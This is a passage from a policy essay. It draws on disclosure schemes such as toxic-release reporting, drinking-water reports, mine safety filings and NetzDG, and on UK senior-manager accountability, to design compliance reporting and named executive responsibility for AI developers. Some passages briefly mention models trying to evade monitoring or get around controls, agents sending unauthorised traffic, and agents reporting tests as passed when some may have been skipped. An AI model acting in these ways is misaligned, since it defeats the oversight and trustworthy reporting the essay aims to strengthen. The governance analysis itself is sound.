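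## What public reporting has changed in other industries

Auditors can make a report more accurate, but the report has no effect unless people use it. For decades, governments have required organisations to publish their failures, and researchers have measured the effects. Some of these schemes led to cleaner water and fewer injuries, while others produced thousands of documents but had little other effect.

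### From publication to changed conduct

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil have studied these schemes at Harvard since the early 2000s. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) describes four steps: an organisation publishes information, someone notices and understands it, that person acts differently, and the organisation sees the reaction and improves. If any step fails, the scheme fails, however good the information is.

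Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles County changed how both diners and restaurants behaved. Since 1997 the county has required restaurants to display a grade of A, B or C in the window, where diners see it as they decide whether to go in. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) cites research that found revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and by 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. Kitchens became cleaner, and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illnesses.

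After Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery, 87% of cardiologists in one survey said the figures had little or no influence on where they sent patients. More than half of the surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill people, whose deaths would worsen their record. Fung and his co-authors would say that this scheme had effects but was not effective, because it changed behaviour without clearly serving its purpose.

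*Full Disclosure* rates eight American schemes in this way. Three were highly effective (restaurant grades, company accounts and mortgage lending data), three were moderately effective and two were ineffective. One of the ineffective schemes required employers to announce factory closures 60 days ahead, which was usually too late for anyone to change the decision.

Organisations sometimes improve before anyone reacts to their disclosures. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, note that some chemical companies cut their pollution before the first figures were published. This makes the chain from report to reader to changed conduct harder to test, since a researcher may find that conduct changed but find no reader who reacted.

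### Toxic releases

The Toxics Release Inventory is the best-known American scheme. Since the late 1980s, factories that handle listed chemicals have had to report each year how much of each they release into the air, water and soil, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had to publish the figures. The list had grown to 581 chemicals by the time the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, published *EPA Actions Could Reduce Environmental Information Available to Many Communities*. By the EPA's count, reported releases fell by about 43% in the first eleven years.

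That figure can't show what the reporting achieved. Nobody had kept such records before, and the requirement took effect at all the covered factories at once, so there was no earlier trend and no obvious comparison group. Researchers have had to test the links between reporting and its possible effects one at a time.

Investors reacted when the EPA first released the data in June 1989. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) compared companies' share prices with what their usual relation to the market would predict, and found that companies with reported emissions lost an average of $4.1 million in value on the day of the release. The drop suggests that investors had not already known how much these companies polluted.

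*Information As Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that companies whose shares fell most on the day their emissions data became public later cut their emissions by more than others in the same industry. This is what we would expect if a falling share price pushes a company to cut emissions, but companies with unexpectedly high emissions may also have had more low-cost ways to cut them. Comparing them with their industry peers only partly removes this problem.

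*Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, Bui's study of petroleum refineries, argues that researchers have given the inventory too much credit and ordinary pollution rules too little, and that state and local governments were probably the inventory's most important users. *Full Disclosure* finds that members of Congress and federal regulators were the quickest to use the data, because some of them had wanted stricter rules for years but had lacked the numbers. Residents seemed to ignore the data, and early research found almost no effect on house prices, but Sanders, an economist at the College of William and Mary, later found that prices fell 2% to 3% where newly covered industries began to report.

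Some of the reported decline was not a real drop in pollution. Companies are allowed to estimate their releases, and some reported less pollution after changing their estimation methods. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared reported air emissions with concentrations measured by EPA monitors and found that large reported drops did not always match the measurements.

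They also used Benford's law, which says that in many natural sets of numbers, about 30% of the figures begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% begin with a 9. Where the monitor readings roughly followed this pattern, honest reports should have done so too. People who guess tend to produce a different spread of first digits. *Full Disclosure* mentions lead and nitric acid as chemicals whose reported figures raised doubts.

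Measuring releases in pounds also misled people. Factories report the pounds of each chemical, but a pound of one can be far more dangerous than a pound of another. Journalists added up the pounds and named the "worst" polluters, which encouraged companies to reduce total pounds rather than danger. Some switched to unlisted chemicals that were not necessarily safer. An AI developer judged on its number of broken commitments would have a similar reason to fix the easiest ones first.

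The EPA now looks for Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) reports that are probably wrong. EPA's *TRI Data Quality* describes checks for factories that reported a sharp change in releases, reported identical quantities for more than two years, or gave different information to another EPA programme. An official could run the same checks on AI developers' reports in an afternoon, for example by comparing the test dates in an annual compliance report with those in the model reports.

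### Drinking water

American water suppliers must send or show their customers a yearly report listing any contaminants they found and any legal limits they broke. Congress added this requirement in 1996, and the first reports covered 1998. This scheme resembles an annual compliance report more closely than the others do.

Suppliers serving at least 10,000 people must mail the report to households, while smaller ones can publish it locally or, if they are very small, provide it on request. This difference gave researchers a comparison group. In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, Bennear and Olmstead (2008) tracked 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Before the mailing requirement, large suppliers averaged about one violation every two years. According to the researchers' summary, *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, mailing the reports cut these suppliers'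 violations by 30% to 44%, and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%.

Bennear and Olmstead later repeated their analysis for the whole country with Baker in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (2022), using records from more than 46,000 suppliers for 1990 to 2001. They matched suppliers that had to publish, mail or post their reports online with similar suppliers that did not, and compared how each group's violations changed. Health violations fell by about 33%, and the improvement lasted for at least the four years they could observe. Requiring suppliers to mail reports or post them online had little additional effect that they could measure with confidence.

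It isn't clear who acted on the reports. Customers could hardly switch suppliers, because nearly every supplier is a local monopoly. Even drinking only bottled water would cut a household's use of piped water by perhaps 3%. Customers could complain to politicians, and in Massachusetts the researchers thought this was the most likely explanation. But the national study found no difference between rich and poor areas, or between areas with different politics, and public pressure might have been expected to produce such differences.

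Baker and colleagues therefore lean towards a simpler explanation, that suppliers found problems while compiling the report and fixed them. Bennear and Olmstead had earlier thought this unlikely, because suppliers already had to report violations to the state. Neither study tested the explanation directly. Both could be partly right, since a manager may file a form with the state every month and still not see the year's failures together until the supplier has to explain them to the public.

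If that is what happened, an AI developer might also improve because its own executives read the draft report, even if almost nobody outside the company reads the final version. The benefit would be largest at a company that had never assembled this information before.

The figures have two weaknesses. Federal auditors estimated that states correctly passed on to the EPA only 76% of health violations and about 16% of failures to monitor and report. Some suppliers also avoided violations without cleaning the water. *Sampling Out* (Bennear et al., 2009) found that Massachusetts suppliers took extra samples for bacteria, and that many more violations would have occurred if they had taken only the number the law required.

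Larger water suppliers could avoid a violation by taking extra samples because their rule was based on a percentage. A supplier that took 40 samples in a month broke the rule if more than 5% of them contained bacteria, so three bad samples (7.5%) were a violation. If the supplier took another 20 samples and all were clean, it would have three bad samples out of 60, or exactly 5%, and would pass even though the water was the same. A developer could lower any failure rate in its report the same way, by adding easy tests.

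The reports also improved little over the years in scope, quality or use, according to the Transparency Policy Project.

### Mine safety in financial reports

An explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010. Congress responded by adding a clause to that year's financial reform law. It required companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, to include their mines' safety records in their quarterly and annual financial reports.

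All of that information was already public. The mine safety agency had kept a database of inspections, violations and injuries on its website since 2000, and usually added new inspection results within a day. The new duty only put the same information in another place, so any effect had to come from more people seeing it.

*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared 2,726 mines whose owners had to report with 23,533 whose owners did not, using data from 2002 to 2013. After the reporting requirement took effect, citations per inspection hour fell by 11% and injuries by 13% in the first group relative to the second. Coal mines also produced less per hour worked, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue.

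The disaster itself could have frightened large companies into taking more care. To check, the researchers looked at a 2006 safety law that followed similar accidents but applied to every mine. The two groups had responded to that law alike, and had followed similar trends in the ten years before the reporting duty. Minor citations, which the reports leave out, did not rise, as they would be expected to if inspectors had gone easier on companies by recording serious violations as minor ones. Such leniency also would not explain the fall in injuries.

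Investors seem to have been the audience for these disclosures. When inspectors issue an imminent-danger order, the owner must announce it to the market within four business days. Share prices fell by 0.41% on average around these announcements, and mutual funds reduced their holdings, especially funds that promise socially responsible investment. Both reactions were stronger than when the same kind of order appeared only on the agency's website.

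That website was obscure, ranking about 54,500th among American sites. It also listed mines under the names of subsidiaries and joint ventures, and the average reporting company owned about 24 mines, so investors would have had to work out which mines belonged to which company. The financial reports matched them up. The reports also put the safety record in front of top managers every quarter, because those managers have to certify them. Companies have to include every serious citation, even immaterial ones.

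Legislators could apply this approach to AI with little extra work by requiring a listed developer to repeat the list of its broken commitments in its annual financial report, under the parent company's name. The effect might be weaker at a company like Google, whose investors care mainly about advertising, although many of the companies in the mining study were not mainly mining companies either. Privately held developers have no publicly traded shares, so disclosure could not affect them through a public share price.

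### Reports that changed little

The UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires businesses with a turnover of at least £36 million to publish an annual statement on what they have done to keep slavery out of their operations and supply chains. The board must approve the statement and a director must sign it. But the company decides what to cover, and it may lawfully state that it has done nothing. An independent review for the government estimated in 2019 that about 40% of the businesses covered were not complying at all. The government can ask a court to order a company to publish, but by 2024 it had never done so.

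These statements on forced labor are hard to compare. One company may describe its staff training and another its policy on suppliers, so a shopper or investor who reads both cannot tell which company is more likely to be selling goods made with forced labor. The signature adds little accountability because the statement contains so few claims that could be false.

The 2010 law that covers mines also requires American companies that use tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold to report each year on whether these minerals came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbours, where armed groups have profited from mining. A court partly struck down this rule on free-speech grounds.

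About 1,300 companies filed the first reports in 2014, and GAO estimated that 67% of them could not determine which country their minerals came from. The origin is hard to trace because an electronics company may be many transactions away from the mine, and smelters combine ore from several places. The following year, about half the companies could say whether their minerals came from the region, up from 30%, and the share changed little after that. GAO concluded in 2024 that peace and security in the country had not improved under the rule.

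A company's admission that it doesn't know is still worth publishing, and the early improvement suggests that some companies looked harder because they had to report. But readers can't reward the better company when neither company knows the answer. Unlike the mine owners in the SEC scheme, who controlled their own mines, a phone maker has little control over a militia.

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) shows how a company can meet a reporting duty by making the thing it must report hard to count. From 2018 until the EU's Digital Services Act replaced most of it, the law required large social networks to publish reports every six months on complaints about illegal content. For the first half of 2018, Google reported roughly 215,000 complaints about items on YouTube, while Facebook reported complaints about 1,704 items, less than 1% of YouTube's number.

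Facebook users could easily flag a post as a breach of the company's own rules, but the separate form for NetzDG complaints was hard to find. Facebook counted mainly the complaints made on that form. In July 2019 Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined the company €2 million for an incomplete report that gave the public a distorted picture of how much illegal content there was and how Facebook dealt with it.

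The fine shows that a regulator can punish a company for misleading numbers as well as missing ones. But it came a year after the report, and €2 million was trivial for Facebook. Readers still had no good way to compare networks with different complaint forms.

### Where AI reporting would fall

No single condition separates the schemes that worked from those that did not, but several tend to appear together.

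| Scheme | Common measure | Audience able to act | Penalty for false figures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Toxic releases** | Pounds of each chemical, often estimated | Regulators and investors | Yes | Reported releases fell by 43%, partly on paper |
| **Drinking water** | Legal limits for each contaminant | Customers, but only through politics | Yes | Health violations fell by about a third |
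| **Mine safety** | Citations written by inspectors | Investors | Yes | Citations fell by 11%, injuries by 13% |
| **Modern slavery** | None | Campaigners and some investors | Almost none | Many businesses ignored the duty |
| **Conflict minerals** | A standard form, but companies often lacked the facts | Investors and campaigners | Yes, but seldom used | Some companies learned more; security did not improve |
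| **NetzDG** | Each network's own way of counting | Regulators | Yes | One network undercounted and paid a small fine |

AI reporting's greatest weakness is its lack of common measures. Each developer writes its own framework, so "we broke two commitments" means different things at different companies. Weil and colleagues warn governments against relying on disclosure when experts have not agreed on how to measure something, or when nobody can explain a risk clearly to the public. Both problems apply to the danger of frontier models, so a legislature should not expect a disclosure law to replace a safety standard.

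They apply much less to conduct. Days and hours are the same at every company, so developers could all report how many days passed between a model's first internal use and its first dangerous-capability test, how many hours their monitoring was off, and how long they took to discover each incident. A law would have to define when internal use begins and what counts as an outage. Otherwise the figures will end up like Facebook's complaint figures, with each developer choosing the definition that makes its number smallest.

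The successful water and mining schemes also measured organisations against rules that somebody else had written, so a mine owner could not reduce its citations by promising less. An AI developer that writes its own commitments can reduce its reported violations this way.

Few ordinary users will read forty rows of commitments before using a chatbot. A hospital or bank about to sign a large contract could act on a report, and so could an insurer or an attorney general. The toxics data suggest that officials who already want to act may be the most important readers. They need a report they can sort and search, with the same fields from every developer, because an attorney general's office is unlikely to have the staff to read several long essays.

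The three state laws already forbid materially false statements about compliance with a framework, but the fines are small compared with the losses investors could cause. A 0.41% fall like the one in the mining study would cost the owners of a $100 billion company $410 million, or 410 times California's maximum fine for one violation. There is no evidence yet that investors would react to a missed safety test as they do to a dangerous mine. If they did, a developer would have far more to lose from disclosing a missed test than from the fine for hiding it, and most of the deterrent would have to come from the chance of being caught.

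Developers have control that phone makers lacked, because they decide when to test a model, who can use it and whether the monitors are on. They have less control over what customers do with a model, and almost none once its weights are public, so reports on how models are used may contain as many unknowns as the early conflict-minerals filings.

### A year without a catastrophe

The water and mining studies could measure an improvement because the failures they counted were common. Thousands of mines receive citations every year, so a fall of 11% is detectable. The catastrophes that AI laws address are rare, so readers learn very little when a developer reports none.

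Statisticians have a shortcut for this called the rule of three. If an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, the upper limit on its probability per trial, at 95% confidence, is about 3/*n*. If the probability is *p*, the chance of no event in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance is 5%, so (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

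Suppose six developers each publish an annual report, and none ever has a catastrophe. If each developer's year counts as one trial, the record rules out only the following levels of risk. The approximation is poor for small numbers, so the table also gives the exact limit.

| Years without a catastrophe | Trials | Rule of three | Exact upper limit on yearly risk per developer |
|---|---|---|---|
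| 1 | 6 | 50% | 39% |
| 5 | 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 50 | 300 | 1% | 1% |
| 500 | 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

After one clean year, the record alone can't rule out a risk as high as 39% per developer per year. Other kinds of evidence may support a lower estimate, but the clean year doesn't. It would take 50 clean years to bring that upper limit down to 1%, which is still alarming for an event that could kill many people.

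The same arithmetic makes it almost impossible to learn from catastrophes whether reporting works. If annual compliance reports halved each developer's yearly risk of catastrophe from 2% to 1%, six developers would have a 55% chance of going ten years without one, compared with 30% without the reports. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence that the reports had helped.

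Real records are weaker evidence still, because the trials are neither independent nor alike. Developers use similar methods and read the same research, so one overlooked flaw could affect several of them in the same month. Models also change, so five years without an incident from models that could not help anyone make a weapon would be almost no evidence about the first model that could.

The report should therefore count events that happen often enough to measure, such as late tests, monitoring outages, attempts by models to get around controls, and near misses. The rule of three is more useful here. If Larkmoor's staff made 300 realistic attempts to launch a model without a test result and the release system blocked every one, the failure rate is probably below 1% per attempt. The attempts have to differ from one another, because repeating one easy attempt 300 times would distort the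 result, as the water suppliers' sampling did.

Counting small failures helps only if they are related to large ones. Experts disagree about whether following mine-safety rules prevents accidents, but Christensen and colleagues could check because mines record injuries as well as citations, and they found that both fell. AI developers can show whether late tests and monitoring outages are becoming less common, but there are too few catastrophes for anyone to check whether reducing these failures makes a catastrophe less likely.

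## Assigning systemic risk to named executives

Many people contributed to Larkmoor's release of L-4 without its biological-weapons evaluation, including the supplier whose test system failed, the release manager, and whoever designed the release process. The executives who set the launch date and the safety team's budget may have contributed too. Each could reasonably say that the lapse was mostly someone else's fault.

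So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article, *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. He preferred to judge each person by what they caused and whether they could have acted otherwise. He thought it a mistake to blame only the person at the top or everyone collectively.

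The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish two forms of this problem. In a responsibility void, nobody is responsible for the outcome. When responsibility is fragmented, several people are responsible, but for different parts of the outcome. Responsibility for Larkmoor's lapse is fragmented, since the release manager is responsible for using the old result and the process designer for the missing check.

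Thompson's *Designing Responsibility* (2017) examines the usual excuses for avoiding blame. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" can't be valid, because it would excuse every person in turn. Ignorance doesn't excuse an executive who should have known that such mistakes were likely, for example because staff were under pressure to finish quickly. But Thompson concedes that the harm from a disaster can exceed all the blame that individuals deserve.

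Thompson therefore proposes naming people in advance to watch how the organisation works and get its defects fixed. If they neglect this, it is clear whom to blame. They have to be both independent and well informed, which is hard to combine because people learn most about an organisation from close colleagues inside it. Thompson also admits that this responds to the problem of many hands by involving more people.

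Making someone "responsible" for a risk can mean four different things:

- **Doing a task**, such as running the evaluation.
- **Owning the risk**, which means having the authority to reduce it and deciding whether what remains is acceptable.
- **Answering for it**, which means explaining the decision to someone entitled to demand an explanation, such as a board.
- **Being punished for it**, by losing pay, a job or money.

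Companies can easily split authority over a release and accountability for its risks between different people. If Larkmoor fired the release manager while the executive who could have delayed the launch explained nothing, it would have punished someone without holding the risk's owner accountable. Calling someone the "risk owner" also doesn't create accountability if that person can't stop a release.

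### The EU Code's four roles

Commitment 8 of the *Safety & Security Chapter* in the European Commission's Code of Practice requires signatories to define responsibilities for systemic risk at every level of the company. It divides these responsibilities into four roles, which Larkmoor could fill as follows.

| Role | Holder at Larkmoor | What the holder should have done about L-4 |
|---|---|---|
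| **Oversight** of how the company manages risk | The board's risk committee | Asked how the company would know if a test had not happened |
| **Ownership** of the risk and of the response to incidents | The chief executive, who delegates research risks to the head of research | Delayed the launch until there was a result |
| **Support and monitoring** | The chief risk officer | Compared the list of launches with the list of test results |
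| **Assurance** to the board that the arrangements are adequate | The head of internal audit, with outside auditors where needed | Checked a sample of earlier releases for missing results |

The Code gives ownership of systemic risk to executives who run research or product development. They have the most reason to launch, but the choice makes sense because they can change a training plan or postpone a release, while a risk officer can usually only object. To offset their incentive to launch, the executive responsible for support and monitoring must not also run research or products. A company that follows the whole arrangement, as appropriate to its models' risks, is presumed to comply, and smaller companies can use a simpler one.

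Management must also monitor whether the people in these roles have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power is easy to overlook, but a risk officer who has to ask the head of research for computing time to test that person's own model has little independence.

Each signatory must describe in its framework how it allocates responsibility, but the Code doesn't require it to publish anyone's name. The Code covers responsibility for systemic risk and accountability to the board. The AI Act's fines for these duties fall on the company, which leaves the punishment of individuals to employers and other laws.

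### The duty New York dropped

New York's RAISE Act once went further than California's law on this point. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), published on 2 January, lists a duty to "designate senior personnel responsible for ensuring compliance". The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) replaced the whole article with one that contains no such duty.

New York's amended RAISE Act requires a large developer to describe its "internal governance practices" for making sure that staff carry out its framework. The three contacts the developer gives the state only receive inquiries and could all be junior lawyers. Early summaries of the act are therefore unreliable on executive accountability. The amended act also lacks the whistleblower protections in California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.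 Without them, officials may find it harder to learn which executive actually made a decision.

Illinois addresses executive responsibility indirectly, through its audit. If a developer has no senior person in charge, the auditor is likely to report it.

### Britain's rules for senior bankers

Britain has tried individual accountability on a much larger scale. In 2013, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had avoided blame for the 2008 financial crisis by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. It warned that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The government responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in March 2016 and now covers insurers and most other financial firms.

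Two regulators run the regime. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms behave. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) explains how the pieces fit together:

- A regulator must approve each senior manager, such as a chief executive, finance chief or chair of the risk committee, before that person starts.
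- Each senior manager has a **statement of responsibilities**, which sets out what that person is in charge of.
- The firm must divide a list of prescribed responsibilities, including whistleblowing and outsourcing, among its senior managers.
- A **management responsibilities map** brings the firm's management and governance arrangements together in one place, so that a regulator can look for gaps and overlaps.

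Some employees below the senior managers, such as important traders, could also do serious damage. The firm itself must certify every year that they are fit for their jobs. When it hires someone for a senior or certified role, it must obtain references covering the previous six years, so that people with bad records can't move quietly from bank to bank.

To hold a senior manager liable when something goes wrong, the regulator has to show that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the part of the business where this happened, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. Parliament originally required managers to prove they had taken reasonable steps, but dropped this requirement before it came into force. The regime's conduct rules contain a similar duty, which the regulator used in the best-known case.

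### The fine at TSB

In April 2018 TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved to a new computer platform built by SABIS, a technology company owned by TSB's Spanish parent. Online, telephone and mobile banking failed almost immediately, and the problems affected all 550 branches.

The statement of responsibilities for Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, included designing and managing the migration. TSB's risk register also named him as the owner of the risk that the migration would cause "operational instability". These records made it easy for the regulator to identify whom to investigate.

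The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) focuses on a letter that SABIS sent about two weeks before the move and that the board never received. SABIS wrote that it was confident the platform would be ready, but some tests were unfinished. SABIS also relied on confirmations from its own suppliers, some of which were hedged and partly described what the suppliers expected to do. Abarca vouched for SABIS's readiness without checking whether SABIS had examined those confirmations critically.

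The PRA acknowledged that he had been instrumental in postponing the migration once already and had believed throughout that TSB would not go ahead until it was ready. It did not accuse him of bad faith, but it found that he should have questioned the letter and made sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after earlier, smaller transfers had problems. The Bank of England said that his failings had contributed to the disruption.

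Five years after the failure, the PRA fined Abarca £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he settled. TSB's own PRA penalty, after a similar discount, was £18.9 million. A written allocation of responsibility made it easier to find the right person, but the process was still slow.

### Has the British regime worked?

In 2018, the regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime after he tried to identify a whistleblower. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* nevertheless describes the later TSB penalty as the first the law firm knew of for an individual's conduct under the regime. The TSB case matters more for AI developers because it concerned an executive's management of a technical risk.

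Public penalties have been rare. The PRA opened investigations into 26 individuals between January 2016 and late 2020, when 16 investigations were still open. Its completed cases mainly concerned breaches of older rules. Firms must notify the regulators when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules, but in about four and a half years the PRA received only 16 notifications about senior managers, who together held roughly 7,850 approved roles.

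A low number could mean that managers behaved well, that firms failed to report misconduct, or that cases were hard to prove. The PRA itself believes the regime works mainly through everyday supervision. When its supervisors find a problem, they increasingly ask the bank to name the senior manager who will fix it. In an internal survey, about 70% of supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account.

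The PRA also surveyed a sample of 140 firms. Among those that answered, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. These figures deserve some suspicion because few banks want to tell their regulator that its rules don't work, and the PRA urged caution for much the same reason. Reid adds in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the sample covered less than 10% of the firms the PRA regulated.

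A separate survey by the Banking Standards Board is a little more convincing because it asked ordinary employees. The share who agreed that their leaders take responsibility, "especially if things go wrong", rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. The rise is encouraging, but we can't tell whether the regime caused it, because the board widened the group of employees it surveyed over those years and had no comparison group of banks outside the regime.

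Managers seem to know what they are responsible for. UK Finance's *SMCR*, a trade body's account of its own survey, reports that they clearly understood how regulators could hold them to account. Some respondents complained that the regime was complex and that people tended to record decisions instead of looking at the firm's culture as a whole. An AI developer could fall into the same habit and make bad decisions even while documenting them well.

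### The 2026 reforms and the missing AI role

The British government and both regulators now want to halve the regime's burden while keeping individual accountability, according to HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms*. They consulted in July 2025 and published their decisions on 22 April 2026. The FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) put most of the early changes into effect two days later.

Firms can now send the regulators changes to statements of responsibilities in six-month batches, as long as they keep their internal records current (TLT's *FCA finalises Phase 1 SM&CR reforms*). The larger changes need new legislation. Forvis Mazars expects them to remove the yearly recertification of staff from statute, repeal detailed legal provisions on statements of responsibilities, and reduce the number of roles that need a regulator's approval (*PS26/6*). HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification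 Regime* (2026) also proposes shorter deadlines for approving managers.

Much of this is unnecessary paperwork. But a six-month delay would work badly for AI developers, because a developer may release several models and reorganise the teams that built them in that time. A legislature borrowing the British regime should keep the statements and the map, and require developers to update them before a new executive takes over a risk.

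British regulators also considered whether financial firms should have a separate senior manager for AI. According to Noon's *AI Governance Is Becoming a Named Accountability* (2026), respondents to their consultation opposed this, and the regulators left AI with the managers of the business areas that use it. The manager in charge of retail lending is therefore accountable for AI that makes lending decisions, even if nobody mentioned AI when they took the job. In its 2020 evaluation, the PRA had likewise preferred to fit new risks, such as crypto assets, into existing roles where possible.

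A bank should probably make its lending manager responsible for the risks of AI used in lending. A separate head of AI might know little about lending and would give the manager someone to blame. At a frontier developer, AI is the whole business, so by the same reasoning the heads of research and product should be responsible for systemic risk, as the EU Code suggests. A chief safety officer can monitor them but should not relieve them of that responsibility.

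### What AI developers have done

AI developers have written down much less than banks about which executives are responsible for risk. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks on whether they included a dedicated executive risk officer, and the median score was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without detailing it. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and it was often unclear who made the final decision or held a veto.

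The researchers scored published documents, so a company with a powerful but unpublicised risk officer would have scored badly. Still, companies can name a risk officer without new scientific research, and governance was the area with the largest gap between the best existing practices and those of the typical company. A developer that copied the strongest governance commitment from each of its peers would have scored 75%, against a median of 20%.

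Anthropic calls its officer the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the October 2024 version of its policy, this officer and the chief executive together approved important training and release decisions, and the officer also handled reports that staff had broken the policy. Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer. That put someone with real authority in charge, but the EU Code's separation rule would make it hard for a head of science to also be the independent monitor.

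OpenAI relied more on committees. Under its April 2025 framework, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the Safety and Security Committee stayed with the non-profit foundation, while the business that builds and sells the models became a separate company under the foundation's control. The committee can order the business to halt a release. Its place in the foundation gives it some distance from commercial pressure, but its members depend on people in another legal entity to tell them about a problem in time.

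The other 2025 frameworks assigned responsibility in different ways. Google DeepMind sent its plans for dangerous capabilities to internal councils for approval. xAI provided for individual "risk owners" in areas such as cyberattacks and loss of control, which is close to the British approach if those people can stop a launch. G42 set up a four-person governance board that included its general counsel and its head of technology risk. The documents usually identified which body discussed a risk, but not which person would have to explain a bad decision.

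### Overrides and committees

Suppose Larkmoor's head of research refuses to launch a new model, L-5, because tests of whether it can evade monitoring are unfinished, but the chief executive decides to launch it anyway. The head of research no longer controls the risk, so the chief executive should take ownership of that decision in writing before the launch.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a record of every consequential decision at a frontier developer. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, who overrode any warning, and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. A public summary would name the person who decided, but an outside supervisor would keep the names of objectors confidential so that junior staff could object safely.

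The head of research remains responsible after being overruled. Under a test like Britain's, a manager who objected in writing and took the matter to the board's risk committee would have good evidence of having taken reasonable steps, while one who only complained informally would not. The chief risk officer should also go to the committee, but may hesitate if the chief executive can immediately dismiss them. A rule like the EU's for large online platforms, which requires the board's approval to remove a head of compliance, would help, though less at a company whose chief executive controls the board.

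Sometimes the chief executive will be right and the head of research too cautious. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore have reviewers judge the decision on the evidence available at the time, not on how things turned out. Otherwise executives would learn to avoid any decision that might later look bad, including sensible ones.

Committ decisions create a problem for a simple test of who made the difference, because it makes a unanimous committee less responsible than a divided one. Suppose five executives vote on L-5 and three votes are enough to launch it. If the vote is 3–2, each member of the majority could have stopped the launch by voting the other way. If it is 5–0, no single member could have, because the launch would still have passed 4–1.

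Thompson avoids this absurd result by asking whether a person's action would have been necessary without the surplus causes. If any two of the five votes are removed, each of the remaining three becomes decisive, so all five members share responsibility. That works as moral philosophy, but an attorney general would still have five people to question, each of whom could claim to have relied on the other four.

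It is simpler for the committee to advise and one person to decide. Rosenbacke and colleagues insist on a person rather than "a committee, function, or title", while keeping a record of everyone else's part. Naming one person can create a scapegoat and distract from a failure of the whole company. The British regime addresses this by also keeping the board collectively responsible, and most of the people the PRA consulted thought individual and collective responsibility complemented each other.

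### Internal use and AI agents

A model can become important inside a company without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose ten researchers at Larkmoor try L-6 in January. By March, 200 employees use it to write code, and in May it starts editing the software that trains its successor. New York requires developers to describe how they review risks when they decide to use a model "extensively internally", but nobody at Larkmoor made that decision.

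The company has to create a decision point. The EU Code expects developers to run lighter tests at trigger points throughout a model's life, and these trigger points can depend on user access or the model's capabilities. Larkmoor could require a signed decision before L-6 has more than 50 users, and another before it can change training software. The head of research should own the risk from the first day of training, so that it has an owner even if everyone misses a trigger. British banks have a senior role for important activities that no other senior manager covers, and Abarca held that role at TSB.

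When a company uses AI agents, it can easily name a supervisor who can't properly check their work. If a Larkmoor engineer has to approve 400 agent actions in an eight-hour day, that leaves an average of 72 seconds for each, with no breaks, and some of the actions will be code changes that would take an hour to understand. The engineer's name will be on every approval, but the executive who set the workload made proper checking impossible and should be held accountable for that.

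Rosenbacke and colleagues would also make a named person responsible for each standing instruction that agents carry out, because agents can keep following an instruction long after its author has changed jobs. They recount that OpenAI engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic from the company's agents in May 2026 but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. A named owner of the agents' instructions might not have understood it either, but would have had a clear duty to find out and the authority to switch the agents off in the meantime.

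The TSB case suggests how a regulator might judge such an executive. If an agent reports that every safety test has passed, and the executive tells the board so without checking, the agent's report is equivalent to SABIS's letter. Reasonable steps would include rerunning a sample of the tests, asking which ones the agent skipped, and reassessing the agent after earlier mistakes. An executive who could not do any of this because the agents work too fast would have to slow them down or tell the board that nobody is really checking their work. Rosenbacke and colleagues use the word "decoration" for a name on a record when the person named can change nothing.

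## Executives who sign for compliance

A record that names Larkmoor's head of research as the owner of a risk makes no claim about what happened. A signed certification does. It puts a person's name to a statement of fact, so that person has a reason to check it first, and an enforcer knows whom to question if it turns out to be wrong. An executive can certify three quite different things:

- **Truth:** the report is accurate, as far as the signer knows.
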